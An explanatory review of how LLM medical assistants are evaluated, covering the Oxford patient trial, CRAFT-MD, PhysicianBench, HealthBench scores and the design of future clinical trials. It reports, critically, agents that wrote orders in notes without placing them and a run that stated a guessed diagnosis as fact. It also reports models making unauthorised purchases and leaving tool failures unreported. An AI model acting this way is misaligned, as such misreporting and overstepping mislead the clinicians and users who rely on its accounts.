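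Every view depends on a condition that simulations tend to build in. Asking first works only if patients give usable answers. A threshold for abstaining, or a model's trained confidence, stays reliable for new patients only if they resemble the old ones. A guideline check requires an accurate record, a marked guess requires a reader who understands it, and approval requires a clinician with time to read.

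### When people describe the symptoms themselves

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues) measured this gap in an Oxford-led randomised trial of 1,298 UK adults. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the right action for each, using a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

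Each participant read one or two scenarios as if they were the patient, then chose an action and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home. Most people in the last group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
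|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chose the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants who used a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. Participants without a model chose the right action about as often and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

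Accuracy on the conditions fell in two places. Given the whole scenario, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time, but in conversation they did so only about 69% of the time, so some of the facts never reached them. Participants then left many of the correct suggestions out of their answers. The models offered an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were right, and 38.7% of the conditions in the participants' final answers were right. People were therefore hardly better at picking the good suggestions than if they had chosen at random. (An answer counted as correct if any one condition matched, so the models may also have gained from giving longer lists.)

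The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in seven of those the participant added symptoms later. The models also misread some messages. Two replies focused on a minor detail, in one case the words "Saudi Arabia". Another problem was that one conversation included both part of an American phone number and the Australian emergency number.

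Two participants described symptoms of the same bleed around the brain to GPT-4o. Both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only the second said that the headache came on suddenly. GPT-4o told the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency, but the first description was also underspecified, and one question about how the headache began might have resolved that.

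Simulated patients did not reproduce these failures. When GPT-4o played the participants, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations and chose the right action in 57.3%. Its results on each scenario only weakly predicted how often real people chose the right action, and did not predict how often they named a relevant condition. MediQ, MedClarify and ALFA all used simulated patients to measure the benefit of asking questions. Their rankings of methods may still hold, but the benefit with real patients could be much smaller or larger.

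The trial is also limited because its participants were not ill, and most of them described their cases far less well than a doctor would. The results therefore apply more directly to agents that interview patients than to agents that answer a doctor's request from the record.

### From exam questions to conversation

Models can diagnose less accurately in conversation than from a written case, even when the patient is a cooperative program. *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models* (Johri, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) introduced CRAFT-MD, which turns 2,000 written cases, mostly exam questions, into conversations. One model plays the doctor, a second plays the patient in everyday language, and a third grades the diagnosis. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy.

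| What GPT-4 had to work from | With four options | Without options |
|---|---|---|
| The full written case | 82.0% | 48.6% |
| A conversation in which it asked questions | 62.7% | 26.4% |
| The patient's opening complaint only | 52.0% | 13.3% |
| A one-paragraph summary of the conversation | 66.9% | 27.2% |

When answer options were provided, accuracy was 19.3 percentage points lower with a conversation than with the written case. Summarising the same conversation in one paragraph recovered 4.2 of those points, so part of the difficulty was piecing together scattered facts. The other 15.1 points were probably lost because some facts never came up. Dermatologists who reviewed a sample of conversations about skin disease judged that GPT-4 had collected the complete relevant history in 71% of them. They could identify a single most likely diagnosis in only 53%, based on what GPT-4 had learned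 by the time it stopped asking questions.

The set-up may explain some of the loss. The prompt told the model to ask about symptoms, medical history, medicines and family history, but many exam cases also contain physical examination findings, which the prompt did not tell it to request.

GPT-4 is now an old model, and later evidence on conversation is mixed. *A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation* found a similar drop on neurosurgery questions. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* found that the accuracy of six models fell by at most 6 points in ordinary simulated consultations, but fell markedly when the simulated patients showed cognitive biases. Conversation itself may therefore be a smaller obstacle than patients who do not behave like a tidy case description.

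### Agents working in a record system

Records cause different problems than patients do, because the relevant fact may be in the file but hard to find. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 tasks based on real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. Each agent worked in a copy of a record system loaded with one patient's real but altered data. It could search the record, order tests, prescribe, make referrals and write notes, and a task took 27 of these steps on average.

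The researchers divided the tasks into 670 checkpoints and used three methods to mark them:

- **Software alone** looks in the record system for the expected order, such as the right drug at the right dose.
- **Software with a language model** handles facts that an agent may word in different ways. For a stroke score, the software calculates the correct value from the record, and the model finds the value the agent reported.
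- **A language model alone** marks reasoning and notes as pass, partial or fail against a detailed list of requirements.

A marking scheme can rest on an assumption, such as that a patient's coded diagnoses are complete. The software calculates the stroke score from those codes, so it would count a stroke that nobody coded as absent. An agent that sensibly reported a range could then be marked wrong, although physicians reviewed every task to catch problems of this kind.

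The table gives the share of tasks completed in a single attempt by the two best models and the best open one.

| Type of task | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and interpretation | 46.2% | 43.6% | 12.8% |
| Prescribing | 41.0% | 28.2% | 14.1% |
| Treatment planning | 40.7% | 21.0% | 14.8% |
| Choosing tests and assessing risk | 54.9% | 38.2% | 27.5% |
| All tasks | 46.3% | 31.7% | 18.7% |

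GPT-5.5 succeeded three times in a row on only 28% of the tasks. This standard is demanding because missing one checkpoint fails the whole task. If an agent had an independent 89% chance of passing each checkpoint, it would complete about 46% of tasks with an average of 6.7 checkpoints. Liu and colleagues compared only models, so their results don't show how a busy doctor would score.

Of GPT-5.5's failed checkpoints, 42.5% were failures of clinical reasoning, 28.1% of documentation, 19.4% of action and 10.0% of data retrieval. Most reasoning failures were omissions, such as a missing dose or safety warning, and outright wrong conclusions were rare. In a typical action failure, the agent wrote the correct order in its note but never placed it, so a doctor who read the note could easily believe that the test had been ordered.

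The researchers found all four kinds of failure in one run by Claude Opus 4.6. The patient was a 69-year-old woman with adrenal insufficiency, a shortage of hormones from the adrenal glands, who had reported fatigue, unstable blood pressure and a fast heartbeat. The agent had to find the cause of her symptoms, check her hormone replacement and write a plan.

1. It retrieved her diagnoses, medicines and test results. The diagnosis list gave adrenal insufficiency as "unspecified".
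2. It searched further and found a note of a phone call. According to the note, she had the secondary form, in which the adrenal glands receive too little stimulation from the pituitary gland. The note attributed this to long-term steroid eye drops and opioids. The agent called it "very informative".
3. It then wrote a plan describing her condition as "most consistent with" the primary form, in which the adrenal glands themselves fail. It cited a high level of renin, a substance involved in controlling blood pressure.
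4. On that basis it recommended fludrocortisone, a drug that patients with the secondary form do not need and that can raise blood pressure and cause fluid overload.
5. In its closing summary, it described her as a patient "with primary adrenal insufficiency", without the earlier qualification.

Asking a question or abstaining would not have helped here, because the agent had already found the answer and then contradicted it. The agent also took something it had earlier marked as a guess and stated it as fact in the summary, which is the part a hurried doctor would read. Checking the plan against the record could have caught both errors.

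The researchers also counted a missing cardiology referral as a failure and described the referral as urgent. But the plan recommended it only if the patient's blood pressure remained poorly controlled after four to six weeks, so the agent was arguably right not to order it yet. Physicians' review had evidently left at least one doubtful judgement in the marking.

PhysicianBench is closer to practice than an exam is, but the agent cannot question anyone. To protect privacy, the researchers shifted test values, removed some diagnoses and medicines, and inserted irrelevant ones. Real records also contain gaps and errors, but they may differ from the ones introduced here.

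### How HealthBench scores asking and hedging

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, focuses on what a model writes to a person. It has 5,000 conversations and about 48,000 marking criteria, which OpenAI created with 262 doctors from 60 countries, according to the technology news site The Decoder. The model replies to the last message of a conversation, and GPT-4.1 is used to check which of the doctors' criteria the reply meets. The score is the total for the criteria met, divided by the maximum possible (HTN, *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems*, 2025).

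Replies earn points for asking for context and for hedging, as they do for other merits. Suppose a man writes, "I have atrial fibrillation. Do I need a blood thinner?" Under invented criteria, a reply might earn 6 points for asking his age and whether he has had a stroke, 5 for making no firm recommendation without those facts, and 4 for explaining that the decision involves weighing the risk of stroke against the risk of bleeding. A reply that met only the last two criteria would score 9 out of 15, or 60%. Nobody answers the model's question, so the test rewards asking but doesn't measure whether the model could use the answer.

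OpenAI has since added HealthBench Professional, which covers clinicians' requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives these scores, all adjusted for length:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Hard | 31.5 | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| HealthBench Professional | 51.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 |

The length adjustment matters because a longer reply has more chances to meet a criterion. On the professional test, it subtracts 1.47 points for each 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-6 Astra's replies averaged 3,185 characters, so the adjustment lowered its score from 68.2 to 64.7. OpenAI considers the original HealthBench close to its "noise ceiling", where it can no longer separate the leading models well. The table gives only overall scores, so it does not show how much of the progress came from models asking better questions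 or hedging better.

Scores from different set-ups are not comparable. GPT-5.2 scored 63.3 in Baichuan's tests but 88 in a *Nature Medicine* study that used 500 HealthBench items, according to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*.

Critics object to having one model grade another. OpenAI responds that GPT-4.1's judgements agreed with doctors' about as well as doctors' judgements agreed with one another's. That is reassuring about random errors, which largely cancel out over thousands of criteria, but less so about a consistent preference, such as one for confident prose or for a style like the grader's own. Training a model against such a grader could strengthen that preference without improving the advice. The grades also don't measure whether a patient understood the reply, and much of the accuracy in the Oxford trial was lost at that step.

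For OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians wrote replies to health conversations with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. Other physicians reviewed 3,500 replies and rated GPT-5.5 Instant's above those the first group had written. They also found that the model less often failed to ask for context it needed. Using physicians as reviewers removes the objection to the grader, but OpenAI was evaluating its own product and did not report any effects on patients.

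### Whether the comparisons with physicians are fair

Several features of these comparisons favour the models. Models normally work through text, whereas doctors limited to typing can't see the patient, hear their tone of voice or examine them. In the first MAI-DxO study, physicians also had to work without reference materials, and the cases came from a journal that publishes unusual ones. A system that readily suggests rare diseases would do well on such cases but might order many needless tests in an ordinary clinic.

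Some comparisons also involve too few doctors to be reliable. In *AgentClinic*, a simulated clinic, physicians correctly diagnosed 54% of cases, compared with 62.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 51.6% for GPT-4. Only three physicians took part, and their score had an uncertainty of ±28.5 percentage points.

Other features favour the physicians. OpenAI gave its physicians unlimited time and no interruptions, unlike a real clinic. A simulated comparison can therefore overstate or understate the difference. It also usually ends with the diagnosis, so it cannot show whether the patient recovered, was harmed by an unnecessary test or came back a week later with something worse. MIRA's strong results on replayed hospital records have the same limit.

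Defenders of the technology reply that newer models are much stronger than those in the critical studies, which is a good reason not to quote the Oxford percentages as if they described current systems. Those percentages come from GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which were in use in 2024. Scores on HealthBench Professional rose by about 13 points between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra alone.

Newer models have also improved at staying within a task. OpenAI tested them in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. When the models were not told when to seek the user's approval, GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase, in 18.8% of runs, compared with 3.4% for GPT-6 Astra. In a test with a broken search tool, GPT-5.6 Sol was ten times as likely as GPT-6 Astra to leave the failure unreported. These tests were not medical, but an agent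 that reports a failed search is less likely to present missing stroke records as evidence that the patient never had a stroke.

However, better medical knowledge alone would not have helped the participants in the Oxford trial much. Given the whole scenario, the models already named a relevant condition 95% of the time, so more knowledge could have added at most five percentage points. To do better, a newer model would have to draw out the missing facts and make its advice easier to follow. OpenAI's physician ratings suggest progress on both, but Bean and colleagues warn that higher benchmark scores may not carry over to real users. Repeating their trial with current models would be a fairly cheap way to find out.

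### What a convincing trial would measure

A trial in ordinary clinics would have to follow patients after the visit and measure several things together, because an agent can improve on one measure by getting worse on another. Researchers could randomly assign clinics to work with or without the agent and compare these measures:

| Measure | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Unsupported statements | Reviewers compare a sample of notes, line by line, with recordings of the visits and the original records |
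| Missed questions | Facts that later changed the diagnosis or treatment, and that the patient or the record could have supplied at the first visit |
| Unnecessary deferrals | Handed-over cases that an independent clinician can safely decide from the same information |
| Actions beyond the request | Orders, messages and prescriptions that the clinician had not asked for |
| Patient outcomes | Deaths, emergency admissions, delayed diagnoses and unplanned return visits over the following months |

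Reviewers should not know which clinics used the agent, and people rather than models should judge at least a large sample. The clinics without the agent need the same checks, since doctors also write unsupported statements and forget to ask questions.

Patient outcomes are the hardest to measure because serious harm is rare. Suppose 1% of patients suffer serious harm from a diagnostic error and the agent reduces this to 0.8%. Researchers would need about 35,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, and more if they assigned whole clinics instead of individual patients. To detect a fall in diagnostic errors from 10% to 8%, they would need about 3,200 patients per group. This helps explain why the Penda study, even with almost 40,000 visits, found fewer errors but no clear benefit to patients.

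A trial of that size takes long enough for the model to become outdated. Bean and colleagues finished collecting data in October 2024 and published their paper in 2026. Researchers could allow updates on fixed dates, record which version handled each visit, and repeat a short test with real users before each update.
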